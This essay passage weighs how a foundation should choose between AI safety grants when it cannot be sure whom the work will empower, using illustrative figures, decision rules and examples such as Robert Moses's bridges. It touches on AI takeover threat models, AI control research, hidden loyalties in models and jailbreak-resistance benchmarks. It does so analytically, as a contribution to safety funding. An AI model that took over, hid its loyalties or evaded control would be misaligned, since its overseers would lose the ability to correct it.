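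Rationalizing differs from lying, because liars don't believe the reasons they give, and from honest error, in which a funder weighs the evidence fairly but gets the answer wrong. Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can also be legitimate. Someone who reads an ice cream makers' study showing that ice cream prolongs life may reasonably assume that it has a flaw and look for it. A foundation may also change its stated reason for a grant when it learns something new, provided it would have dropped the grant if the news had been bad.

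Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that a person is probably rationalizing if they would have stayed about as confident without the stated reasons, and would not have found those reasons good enough without the prior preference. But a biased person sometimes finds excellent reasons, so evidence that a board rationalized does not show that it chose a bad grant. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, suggests that inventing reasons for one's actions can be useful, because it may pass information between different kinds of mental process. For example, a programme officer's liking for an applicant may reflect things the officer has noticed but cannot yet put into words.

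Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect rationalization to be especially common on moral and philosophical questions, because people care about the answers, rarely get feedback that would correct them, and rely heavily on what seems plausible. All three conditions also apply to judgments about power effects. Schwitzgebel and Ellis see little reason to think that intelligence, expertise or vigilance protects anyone, and they suspect that intelligence and expertise may make the problem worse.

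### Three reasons out of ten

Suppose ten considerations bear on a project's power effects, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose the project, independently of the others. The number in favour then behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, one has no heads, ten have one and 45 have two. The chance that at least three considerations favour the project is therefore

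1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 94.5%

An opponent has the same chance of finding three considerations against it, and both sides can find three 89% of the time. With twenty considerations, the advocate's chance rises to 99.98%. So an advocate's list of three reasons for funding it is almost no evidence that it should be funded, even if all three are true.

How the advocate chose the reasons matters more than how many there are. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are ten considerations, and each has a 60% chance of favouring a good project and a 40% chance of favouring a bad one. An advocate can then find at least three favourable considerations for 98.8% of good projects and 83.3% of bad ones. A board that was 50% confident that the project was good should therefore move only to 54% after hearing three from the advocate. If three considerations drawn at random all favoured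 the project, the board should move to 77%. If it saw all ten, with seven in favour and three against, it should move to about 84%.

Real considerations overlap and differ in weight, and a single strong one can rightly settle a question, but the calculation still shows why sign uncertainty helps rationalizers. When there are many considerations on both sides, an advocate can reach either conclusion by omitting some of them, whereas omitting a few changes little when nearly all support the same conclusion. Someone who likes grant A, the research on more obedient models, can mention that regulators would get dependable systems and leave out what companies would gain.

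### What Bostrom counted as protective

In 2002, Bostrom recommended superintelligence and surveillance, among other technologies. Opinion has since largely turned against both, which may look like evidence that such classifications are rationalizations. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, so it was better to have it in time to help against nanotechnology, since getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case having it early would make matters worse.

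Bostrom recommended surveillance because it could make necessary regulations easier to enforce. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could use it too, and he favoured letting citizens also watch the agencies that watch them. He still thought surveillance very much worth promoting on balance. The footnote gives the objection little prominence, but someone hiding the other side would have left it out. Nothing in the paper suggests that he wanted these conclusions for some other reason and then looked for arguments to support them.

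The case better fits Nielsen's suggestion that what counts as protective depends on the fears of the time. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. This affects which considerations occur to them, even before they favour a conclusion, so it can mislead someone who has no stake in the answer. Knowing about such biases may not help much. Bostrom advised readers of his paper to trust boring hypotheses more and dramatic ones less, yet in it he judged superintelligence largely by what it would do about nanotechnology.

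Opinion may also turn again. Nielsen finds it increasingly plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its protective technologies.

### Robert Moses's bridges

A story about power can also spread because it fits what people already believe about someone. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that designers can build social inequality into physical things. His most famous example was about 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and so keep out the poor and black New Yorkers who might have taken them to his park at Jones Beach.

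Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputed this. He could trace the claim about Moses's intention only to two interviews that Caro held decades after the event. American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, so Moses did not need low bridges to stop them, and higher ones would have cost much more. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel, but he thought the story succeeded because of the lesson people drew from it. Some people embellished it when they retold it, for example by making the parkways the only way to the beaches.

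Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* reports that Thomas Campanella, a professor of city planning, had also always doubted the story, although he saw ample evidence of Moses's bigotry. In 2017 he compared the bridges on 20 New York parkways. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that clearances on the Southern State Parkway, which Moses built, were usually at least a foot lower than on the others.

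This measurement is stronger evidence than Moses's reputation, because it could have shown that his bridges were no lower than others. The ban on buses explains why Moses could build low bridges, but it also covered other parkways, so it doesn't explain why his were lower. The difference gives Caro's account some support, but it doesn't prove what Moses intended, and it is even weaker evidence that the bridges kept anyone off the beach. A funder mainly needs to know the effect, and the argument over Moses's motives has produced little evidence about that.

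### Safetywashing

AI researchers have made some progress by measuring what they used to argue about. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that people were presenting ordinary improvements in AI capability as progress in safety. For several areas of safety research, they gave plausible arguments both that the area was distinct from capability research and that it was not. They concluded that such arguments were a poor guide, so they measured the relationship between safety and capability instead.

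Researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. This score was the weighted combination on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones.

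About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including a test of how well a model's answers please people (0.79). Correlations varied widely among four tests of resistance to hostile inputs, although the same verbal arguments would have applied to all four. An older test, made of examples chosen to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82. The other three, which tested resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

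Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research when funders want to pay for it. This claim rests on reasoning about incentives, since a benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can't show why anyone chose to work on it. A property can still be important when that correlation is high, but a high correlation suggests that the property will improve as models do, whether or not a foundation funds the work.

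Their models are long out of date, but later studies support the warning about labels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. One score from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. *Safetywashing* had found that bias tests as a group correlated relatively weakly with capability, so a funder who relied on that finding could have misjudged this score.

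Other papers extend the criticism. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% measure safety only by a pass rate, which ignores how bad each failure would be. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adapts *Safetywashing*'s approach to check what academic papers claim about AI's capabilities.

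Nobody has a comparable measure of power effects, though parts of them can be measured. For example, before calling grant B a project for overseers, the foundation could check whether outside auditors find as many hidden loyalties with the tools as a developer's own staff do. If the staff find far more, the label is doubtful.

### Motives on the other side

The charge of rationalization also applies to the critics. A researcher who enjoys making models more obedient, and earns a good living from it, has a motive to call the work's effects on who holds power unpredictable, because the researcher can then carry on without thinking about them.

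Winner describes an institution with a similar motive. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in one pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their charges "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application".

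The university had an obvious interest in this conclusion. That does not make it false, but the conclusion goes too far. Nobody could have known in 1950 how many farms would close, and Winner reports that even two people who studied the controversy cleared the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. But once the researchers knew roughly what the machine would cost, they could have worked out which farms could afford it and taken that into account without giving up practical research.

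Uneven standards are a better sign of rationalization than motives are, since nearly everyone in this dispute has a motive. Someone is applying two standards if they say that nobody can foresee whom grant A will strengthen but are confident that it will help prevent an AI takeover. So is a supporter of grant B who treats every gain for companies as a threat and every gain for regulators as harmless. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that people can also rationalize dismissing others' views by being quick to accuse them of rationalizing.

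Sceptics should also make predictions that can be tested. Saying only that nobody can know gives them an advantage over someone who predicts that grant B will help courts, because only the prediction can turn out to be wrong. A sceptic could instead predict that forecasts of who will use the tools will do no better than chance.

### Safeguards and their limits

A foundation can make rationalization harder by writing down its predictions before it awards a grant. For grant B, it might give a 40% chance that a court or legislature will have used the tools on a government-run model by the end of 2028. It would also name a bad sign, such as only developers and the executive using the tools. Nobody could then quietly count sales to ministries as the intended success.

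Some evidence for this comes from hiring. *Constructed Criteria* describes three studies in which people assessed applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. They tended to decide that a job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. A foundation could likewise settle its criteria before opening the applications. Committing early may work less well for research grants, because a board can often guess which applicants a criterion will favour.

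A board can make its written predictions come true by predicting only easy things, and the predictions cannot show what would have happened without the grant. They also need a date that outsiders can check. Few funders hold themselves to the standard that Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of AI safety tests. They wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but called all their analyses exploratory because nobody had independently timestamped their notes and they had planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

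Another safeguard is to ask whether the opposite finding would have counted against the project. Suppose supporters of grant B cite a survey showing that companies rarely audit their models, which they say proves the need for better tools. If they would have cited frequent audits as proof of demand, the survey does not support the grant. By the rules of probability, a finding can raise confidence in a claim only if the opposite finding would lower it. If the foundation is 60% confident that B will spread power, and a favourable survey would raise this to 70%, an unfavourable one must lower it, to 50% if the two results are equally likely.

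People are bad at judging how they would have reacted to a result they did not get, so it is better to ask the question before the survey. The question also misses any consideration that nobody has raised.

Evaluators with different interests are better at finding those. With the ten considerations, an opponent who listed everything against the project would let the board count both sides. The foundation could ask an engineer at an AI company and a civil liberties lawyer to write the strongest case against grant B, since they would probably object to different things. But several evaluators can make the same mistake. Many authors repeated the story of Moses's bridges, but the repetition added no evidence to Caro's two interviews. Evaluators who all work in AI may also share the fears that are common at the time.

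Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation, as do Ren and colleagues. It can catch judgements that have gone out of date or rested on too little evidence. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A funder who acted on the first result would have planned around a trade-off that was probably an accident of the sample.

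Re-evaluating a grant cannot undo the publication of a method. It also gives the board another chance to rationalize, because people tend to defend conclusions that make their earlier choices look reasonable. The foundation should therefore have someone other than the grant's original backers re-evaluate it, using the signs the foundation wrote down at the start.

Nielsen also wonders whether prediction markets could help. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, and people who trade on wishful thinking lose money. The foundation could open two markets on whether courts will use the tools, one that applies if it funds grant B and one that applies if it does not. After deciding, it would cancel the trades in the market that no longer applies. The difference between the prices would be a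 rough estimate of how much the grant changes the chance that courts use the tools. That estimate would be misleading if the board tended to fund B only when courts were already interested, because the difference would then partly reflect that interest. Few people would trade on such a small question, and a company with a stake in the answer could move the price cheaply.

Markets are least useful for the outcomes that people fear most. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that betting on human extinction is foolish because even the winner could not collect. Someone who bet correctly that a small group would seize power might have the same problem if the new rulers refused to honour the contracts.

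## Choosing research that does well under many assumptions

A foundation that distrusts its forecasts can look for research that does acceptably whichever assumptions turn out to be right. People call such a choice robust, but they use the word for three different claims, and one can be true of a grant when another is not.

### Three meanings of "robust"

A grant is robust across scenarios if its results are acceptable in every future on a stated list. It is robust across probabilities if its expected total is acceptable under every probability function the funder accepts. It is robust across values if people who disagree about which outcomes are worse all find it acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, note that one can judge an option either by states of the world or by probability distributions over them, so the first two kinds of robustness are easy to confuse.

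A grant that does good in every scenario has a positive expected total whatever probabilities the funder assigns to those scenarios. A grant that does harm in some scenario can also have a positive expected total under every probability function the funder accepts. For example, the earlier project averts 10 units of harm if it succeeds and causes 5 if it backfires. If every function the funder accepts puts the chance of backfiring between 10% and 60%, the project's expected total is between +1 and +8.5 units, so it is robust across probabilities.

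Grant B, for tools that detect hidden loyalties, does between 0.06 and 0.26 units of good in the illustrative figures, but its total can be negative under some people's moral views. The lowest figure comes from assuming that a power grab by a company becomes 0.20 percentage points less likely and one by a government 0.25 points more likely, and that each would do 80 units of harm. If someone instead thinks a government's power grab would do more than 104 units of harm, over 30% more than a company's, the total becomes negative. Many people hold views at least that strong, and others hold the opposite view just as strongly.

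The kind of robustness an advocate needs depends on the claim. DiGiovanni asks whether anyone can show that one action is better for the world as a whole. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he counts one strategy as better only if it has the higher expected value under every precise way of filling in what we don't know, so he needs robustness across probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all probability estimates of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They want robustness across scenarios, meaning policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their key assumptions prove wrong. They also want policies that people with very different values can accept, since they think a state should not restrict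 freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. A private foundation has less need than a government for such broad acceptance, because it spends its own money.

### Running options through many futures

Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when they can list possible futures but cannot say how likely each is. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of the wall that protects London from the Thames. If engineers build it too low, the city floods, and if they build it too high, they waste a great deal of money. But climate models cannot reliably predict local water levels in 2100.

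The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method for such problems called robust decision-making. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. They built a computer model of an economy with many different energy users and listed three options: a tax, a subsidy, or both. They used data and theory to confine each uncertain quantity to a plausible range, and a search program picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possible futures. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and measured each option's regret in each scenario, which is how far it fell short of the best option in that scenario. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology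 became cheaper at scale or people learned about it by adopting it. In the last step of robust decision-making, analysts search the full range of values for futures in which the favoured policy fails, use these failures to design new options, and repeat the analysis.

The search for failures is probably the most useful part for a foundation. The foundation could use the same futures to test the version of grant B that also gives the tools to courts. It may find that this version fails where courts have no staff who can carry out an audit, and add money for training. None of this needs a computer. Thorstad describes a simpler tradition in which planners use two to four written scenarios, as when an oil company compares drilling projects under high, moderate and low political stability.

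Robust decision-making in the strict sense needs a problem that people understand well enough to model. Engineers can calculate what a given water level would do to a wall of a given height, even if they can't predict the level. Because nobody can calculate what a given government would do with an auditing tool, the foundation would have to put its own guesses about politics into the model, and running the model a thousand times would not make those guesses more accurate.

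Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether analysts who measure robustness bring back the probabilities they claim to do without. If the same conditions drive both grants' totals, grant A is ahead only in the top tenth of the range. Calling B the robust choice because it is ahead in the other 90% treats equal stretches of the range as equally important, much as someone would who thought them equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer. Until someone gives one, a funder should treat a count of favourable scenarios as a description of the list of scenarios, since whoever wrote the list could have included more of one kind.

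In the full article, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that these methods are heuristics, practical procedures that often lead to good decisions, and not definitions of a good decision. A shopper who takes the first ripe, unblemished apple under a certain price is using a heuristic. Analysts who use robust decision-making likewise ignore some information and don't draw every conclusion their information supports. In return, they get guidance on the whole process, including how to find options and when to stop looking. This answers the economist who asks why the foundation doesn't maximise expected value. Even if the best grant is the one with the highest expected value, trying to calculate that value may be a poor way to find the grant when data are sparse. The methods also suit institutions, which have staff and money, deliberate in groups and have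 to explain their decisions.

But heuristics work well in some settings and badly in others, so a record of results matters. Analysts have used robust decision-making for energy and water investments, where people eventually learn whether the supply is reliable. Nobody has compared grants chosen by this method with grants chosen by best guess. Thorstad gives the foundation a good reason to try the method, but a much weaker reason to trust its results for A and B.

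### Worst cases and regrets

Two simple rules need no probabilities beyond those already in the ranges. One picks the option whose worst total is highest, and the other picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets below are calculated assuming that the two grants' totals vary independently.

| Illustrative figures (units) | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | −0.12 | 0.38 |
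| Grant B | +0.06 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.28 |

B is the best choice under both rules. If the foundation funded B, the most it could miss out on is 0.22 units, which would happen if B produced 0.06 when A would have produced 0.28. If it funded neither, it could miss out on the 0.28 from A. If it funded A, it could end up 0.38 worse off, by losing 0.12 when B would have gained 0.26.

Changing one invented number by less than a tenth of a percentage point overturns the result. B's worst total assumes that the grant makes a power grab at most 0.05 percentage points more likely. If a critic raises that limit to 0.14, the worst total becomes 0.10 − 0.14 × 0.8 = −0.012 units, and the first rule favours funding neither grant.

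The regret rule switches as well, because B's largest regret rises to 0.292 units, just above the 0.28 for funding neither. Oddly, the switch depends on A's application, which the foundation turns down anyway. If only B had applied, funding it would risk a regret of 0.012 and declining it a regret of 0.26, so under this rule the foundation should fund B. Once A applies too, the foundation should fund neither. The switch happens only if the totals vary independently. If the same conditions drive both, A is never more than 0.02 units ahead of B, and the regret rule still picks B by a wide margin.

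Whoever sets the ranges can therefore decide the outcome. In an online discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods conceded that the charge of arbitrariness was justified, but replied that researchers have ways of finding relevant scenarios and that planning for wildly unrealistic worst cases would do more harm than good. That is fair, but deciding which cases are too unrealistic to include still takes judgement. The foundation can at least report how far a range has to move before the verdict changes. For B, that is 0.075 points, from 0.05 to 0.125.

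Info-gap decision theory takes a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable. With the midpoints of the ranges as best guesses, A raises the chance of a power grab by 0.15 points and does net harm above 0.25, so its margin is 0.10. B lowers the chance by 0.075 points and does net harm only if it raises the chance by more than 0.125, so its margin is 0.20, twice as large as A's. This comparison uses the ranges only to set the best guesses, and it depends heavily on those guesses. It also means little if errors about B are likely to be twice as large as errors about A.

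### Better public information

Hadshar looks for measures that help against several threats at once. In her December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, she said people should still be very uncertain about which route to concentrated power matters most. She leaned towards work that helps people understand what is happening, such as AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wanted legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems, so that the executive would not be the only branch of government with them.

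Such work could help people resist a coup, a company's growing economic dominance, or gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do, even if no one seizes power. Hadshar thinks audits for secret loyalties would do little about gradual disempowerment. Grant B is therefore less robust than it appears from its figures, which cover only AI takeovers and power grabs.

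*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a note from April 2026, argues for such interventions and deliberately leaves the case against them to others. Control of information has played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies. Voters who understand their own interests are less likely to give a would-be autocrat a majority, and courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. Some tools, such as software that gathers public evidence for journalists, would help even if few people adopted them. Developers can also build them without waiting for a new law.

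The history shows that people who want power also want control of information. It is weaker evidence that better tools would stop them, because the tools help only if the right people adopt them in time. Hadshar accepts that an executive might be strong enough to ignore an informed public, or might collude with powerful companies against the public. She also told Qureshi that AI systems run by big technology companies could shape what people believe, which would be a serious problem for a court that relied on such a system.

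Information is also useful only while the people who have it can still act on it. If AI systems had replaced most soldiers and officials, even a well-informed public might have little work left that it could refuse to do. Hadshar herself fears that many people would accept losing their political rights for enough money. Tools for courts and legislatures seem more likely to stay useful than tools for the general public, because those bodies already have formal powers, though they too depend on others to carry out their orders.

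### Less racing, more checking

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call social measures "uniform improvements" if they reduce either the risk of AI takeover or the risk of catastrophic misuse by people without increasing the other. Their main example is less racing between developers, because developers in a hurry take less care over every kind of risk. They also suggest compulsory outside assessments before a system's release, clearer liability for harm, and rules that make AI companies check who their customers are.

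If a measure reduces both the risk of human dictatorship and the risk of AI takeover, people can support it whether they think a dictatorship would be a tenth as bad as a takeover or twice as bad. This comparison is one of the value disagreements that divide funders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that believing a measure will reduce one risk gives no clear reason to think it will increase the other. They treat this as a real but defeasible reason to favour such measures over narrow technical work.

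A measure's effect on who holds power depends largely on its details. A race might slow because several developers reach an agreement that each can verify. It can also end because one developer wins or a government merges the competitors into a single project, and either of those would concentrate power. Compulsory assessments give power to the assessor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat all human misuse as one risk, so they can miss a shift from misuse by companies to misuse by governments, the shift that worries Hadshar. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether private firms or governments will eventually build AGI, which makes it hard to say whom an assessor would be checking. In their example of a measure with mixed effects, publishing the weights of powerful models spreads control and helps independent safety researchers, but also gives more people the chance to misuse the models.

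*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty favours cooperation over racing. Even experts disagree about what current AI systems can do, and some research is secret, so a country that bids for dominance cannot know that it would win. The same uncertainty could also frighten a government into racing in case its rival is ahead. Research on how rivals could verify each other's promises would address that fear directly, so a funder who wants less racing could start with that.

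### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to deal with harm, including by acting beforehand to limit the damage. They call many resilience policies "no regret" because these would help however AI develops. Examples include protecting a free press and whistleblowers, training more technical experts for government, and building early-warning systems. Other policies, such as releasing open models and having several competing regulators, would help if AI remains a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these too, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course.

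Few advocates state the limits of their robustness claim so clearly. But "no regret" is too strong when money is limited. Suppose a resilience grant is worth 0.05 units in every scenario. It does no harm, but if the foundation funds it instead of grant A, and A would have done 0.28 units of good, the foundation has given up 0.23 units. Under both of the rules above, the resilience grant would rank slightly below B.

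The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make any estimate of AI's limits irrelevant. Whistleblower laws would probably still do some good in that future, though perhaps far too little. A policy can therefore be helpful, or at least harmless, in every scenario and still leave people unprotected in the worst one.

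The writer Derek Thompson argues that exceptional government restrictions on AI are justified because AI develops abilities that surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reply that open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions gain little time. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that defenders used the same tools to make software safer. They admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

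They also concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. A foundation could take this as a reason to fund resilience, since governments neglect it, or as a warning that the research it funds will go unused. The foundation would need to ask which agency would act on the results.

Resilience also affects who holds power. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that firms and nations that cope well with repeated AI accidents could overtake those that won the initial race, and that modest advantages in resilience could grow into decisive ones. So a foundation that helps one country's agencies may strengthen that country against others. It could reduce this effect by publishing defensive methods that anyone can use, as long as they do not also help attackers.

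### Aiming at lock-in

Some altruists respond to ignorance about the distant future by concentrating on events that could soon fix its course, such as an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship. They call such an event a lock-in. Preventing a bad lock-in looks like a robust aim because the event could happen soon and its effects would last.

DiGiovanni thinks this strategy needs two kinds of robustness that people often confuse. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), he defines outcome robustness as the claim that moving some target in a given direction would do good on balance. Implementation robustness is the claim that a project would move the target in that direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

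Research against AI takeover could fail on either count. DiGiovanni argues that it is unclear whether a future in which humans colonise space would be better than one in which misaligned AI does, since each description covers futures that differ enormously. The research might also raise the risk of takeover by making AI companies complacent, or make a war between great powers more likely.

DiGiovanni works through the case of AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He supposes that such work changes the chance of rogue AI locking in its values by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the chance of relatively benevolent humans locking in theirs by between −0.5 and +1. The work then does good on some estimates and harm on others. He says that he made up the numbers, and that this is his point, because he thinks no evidence justifies narrower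 ranges. The example shows what follows if we are that ignorant, but it doesn't establish that we are. Someone who thinks control research is at least four times as likely to prevent a takeover as to cause one will reject the first range.

A funder can also choose a more limited goal than improving the whole future. For example, the foundation might want courts and legislatures to be able to find out, over the next ten years, whom the most important AI systems serve. If it values that for its own sake, the main question is how to achieve it.

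In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, however, DiGiovanni sets three conditions for narrowing one's concern in this way. The chosen domain must be natural rather than contrived. The funder must have good grounds to expect to do good overall within it. And the project must not have large side effects of unclear direction in other domains that are no more speculative than the chosen one. The foundation's goal seems natural enough, and the access terms in grant B give it some grounds to expect success. The third condition is harder to meet because, although the narrower goal excludes effects on distant galaxies, the same tools could make a government's power grab more likely within the same ten years.

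### Splitting the budget

A foundation that can't decide between A and B could fund some of each. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that half the money buys half the effect. An even split has a worst total of −0.03 units, which is worse than B alone. But if the grants' totals vary independently, the split's largest regret is 0.19, compared with 0.22 for B. The best split by this measure puts about 63% of the money into B and cuts the largest regret to 0.14. If the same conditions drive both totals, splitting hardly helps, because the best split puts 90% into B and cuts the largest regret only from B's 0.020 to 0.018.

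Diversification works only when the projects would fail for different reasons. If three projects each have a 50% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, there is a 12.5% chance that all three fail, but if they all depend on the same law, that chance is 50%. Hadshar uses this to argue for better public information, because many other measures depend on governments or on AI companies' policies and could all fail together if the political climate turned against them. She calls information tools approximately uncorrelated with the rest. That seems optimistic, since a government hostile to AI regulation might also be hostile to journalists, and the tools may run on the same companies' models. The tools would still diversify a portfolio made up entirely of proposals for new laws.

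The simplest way to diversify is to divide money equally among categories of research. Thorstad notes that this rule sometimes compares well with the complex strategies of institutional investors. But investors have established asset classes, while a foundation has to invent its own categories. If it counts auditing, control and robustness research as three categories and public information as one, technical work gets three quarters of the budget, whereas technical work gets half if it all counts as one category. Equal division also wastes money when a project's share is less than the minimum it needs to achieve anything.

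Splitting money among projects doesn't protect a foundation if all its grants share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. If every project strengthens regulators and the regulators turn out to be the danger, funding more projects only repeats the mistake. More grants also mean more chances to do something irreversible. If each of ten projects independently had a 2% chance of publishing a method that does lasting harm, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%.

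## Keeping options open until more is known

A foundation that fears an irreversible mistake can sometimes wait until it knows more. Option value is the gain from keeping the choice open. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the value of keeping options open with the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. Farming brings a known income, but nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it brings a total of 320, against 140 for clearing it then. If it proves less valuable, keeping it brings only 60, and clearing it still brings 140. An owner who waits can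 choose the better option in each case, which averages 230 at even odds. An owner who commits now to keeping the forest for ever gets 320 or 60, an average of 190. In the OECD's example, a plain comparison of expected values would favour clearing the forest at once over keeping it for ever, but waiting is better than either.

The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, since it still compares options by expected value. But waiting is worthwhile only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one option is hard to undo, and useful information will arrive before the next decision. As the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if the ignorance remains.

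Few studies have measured how much option value matters, and their results differ. According to the OECD, one study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the cleanup.

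### What a foundation can undo

The online post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an action's effects would fade if people stopped supporting them, and how far people could reverse them if they tried.

By this test, a one-year grant is fairly reversible. The foundation can decline to renew it, and most of its direct effects will fade, although the researchers will keep the skills they learned. Publishing a technique is much harder to reverse, because nobody can make its readers forget it. An entrenched ruler is even harder to remove, because the ruler works to stay in power and can punish anyone who tries to end their rule. A foundation therefore usually has more need to delay the publication or adoption of a technique than to delay paying for the research.

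### A pilot for grant A

Suppose that grant A, the research on more obedient models, has a total effect of either +0.28 or −0.12 units, with equal probability. These are the two ends of its original illustrative range. Funding it now is worth

½ × 0.28 − ½ × 0.12 = 0.08

Now suppose a pilot study would reveal which total is correct, and that the delay would cost 0.03 units in later safety benefits. The foundation would fund A only after a good result, so the pilot is worth

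½ × 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.11

The pilot gains 0.06 units by avoiding the bad outcome and loses half of that through delay.

Suppose the pilot can be wrong, and gives the right answer with probability q, whichever answer that is. Funding A only after a good result is then worth 0.20q − 0.06, before accounting for the loss from delay. This exceeds the 0.08 from funding A immediately only if q is above 0.70. With a less accurate pilot, A would still have a positive expected total after a bad result, so the foundation would fund it anyway and the pilot could not change the decision. Once the loss from delay is included, q has to exceed 0.85. A pilot that is right 80% of the time gives the foundation useful information, but waiting for it is worth only 0.07 units, less than funding A immediately.

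The even odds are invented too, but a fully accurate pilot beats both funding A now and declining A whenever the probability that A does good is between about 11% and 75%. A foundation that can't narrow its probability beyond this range still has reason to run the pilot, because the pilot is the best choice under every probability function it accepts.

Wrongly dropping a good version of A loses 0.28 units, more than twice the 0.12 lost by wrongly funding a bad one. A pilot that never rejects a good version would be worth running if it caught just over half of the bad ones. So the foundation should probably stop A only if it finds clear signs of harm.

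Whether a pilot is worthwhile also depends on what else the foundation could fund. If the same conditions determine both grants' totals, then grant B, for tools that detect hidden loyalties, does 0.26 units of good when A does 0.28, and 0.06 when A does harm. A pilot for A could then improve on funding B by only 0.01 units on average, which is less than the pilot costs, so the foundation should fund B without waiting.

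### Stages, secrecy and research into the sign

A foundation can build a pilot into the grant. It might pay for one year of work on small models, on condition that the researchers publish nothing until a review. If the pilot does part of the research that A needs anyway, the foundation loses less time. But this works only if the first year produces evidence about A's effects. The pilot could show whether the method needs access to a model's weights, and the foundation could meanwhile ask regulators whether they would use the method. Neither would show what a government would do with an army of obedient AI systems. People have been better at predicting who will use research than how its use will change the balance of power, so 85% accuracy seems more plausible for predictions about who will use A than for predictions about its effect on that balance.

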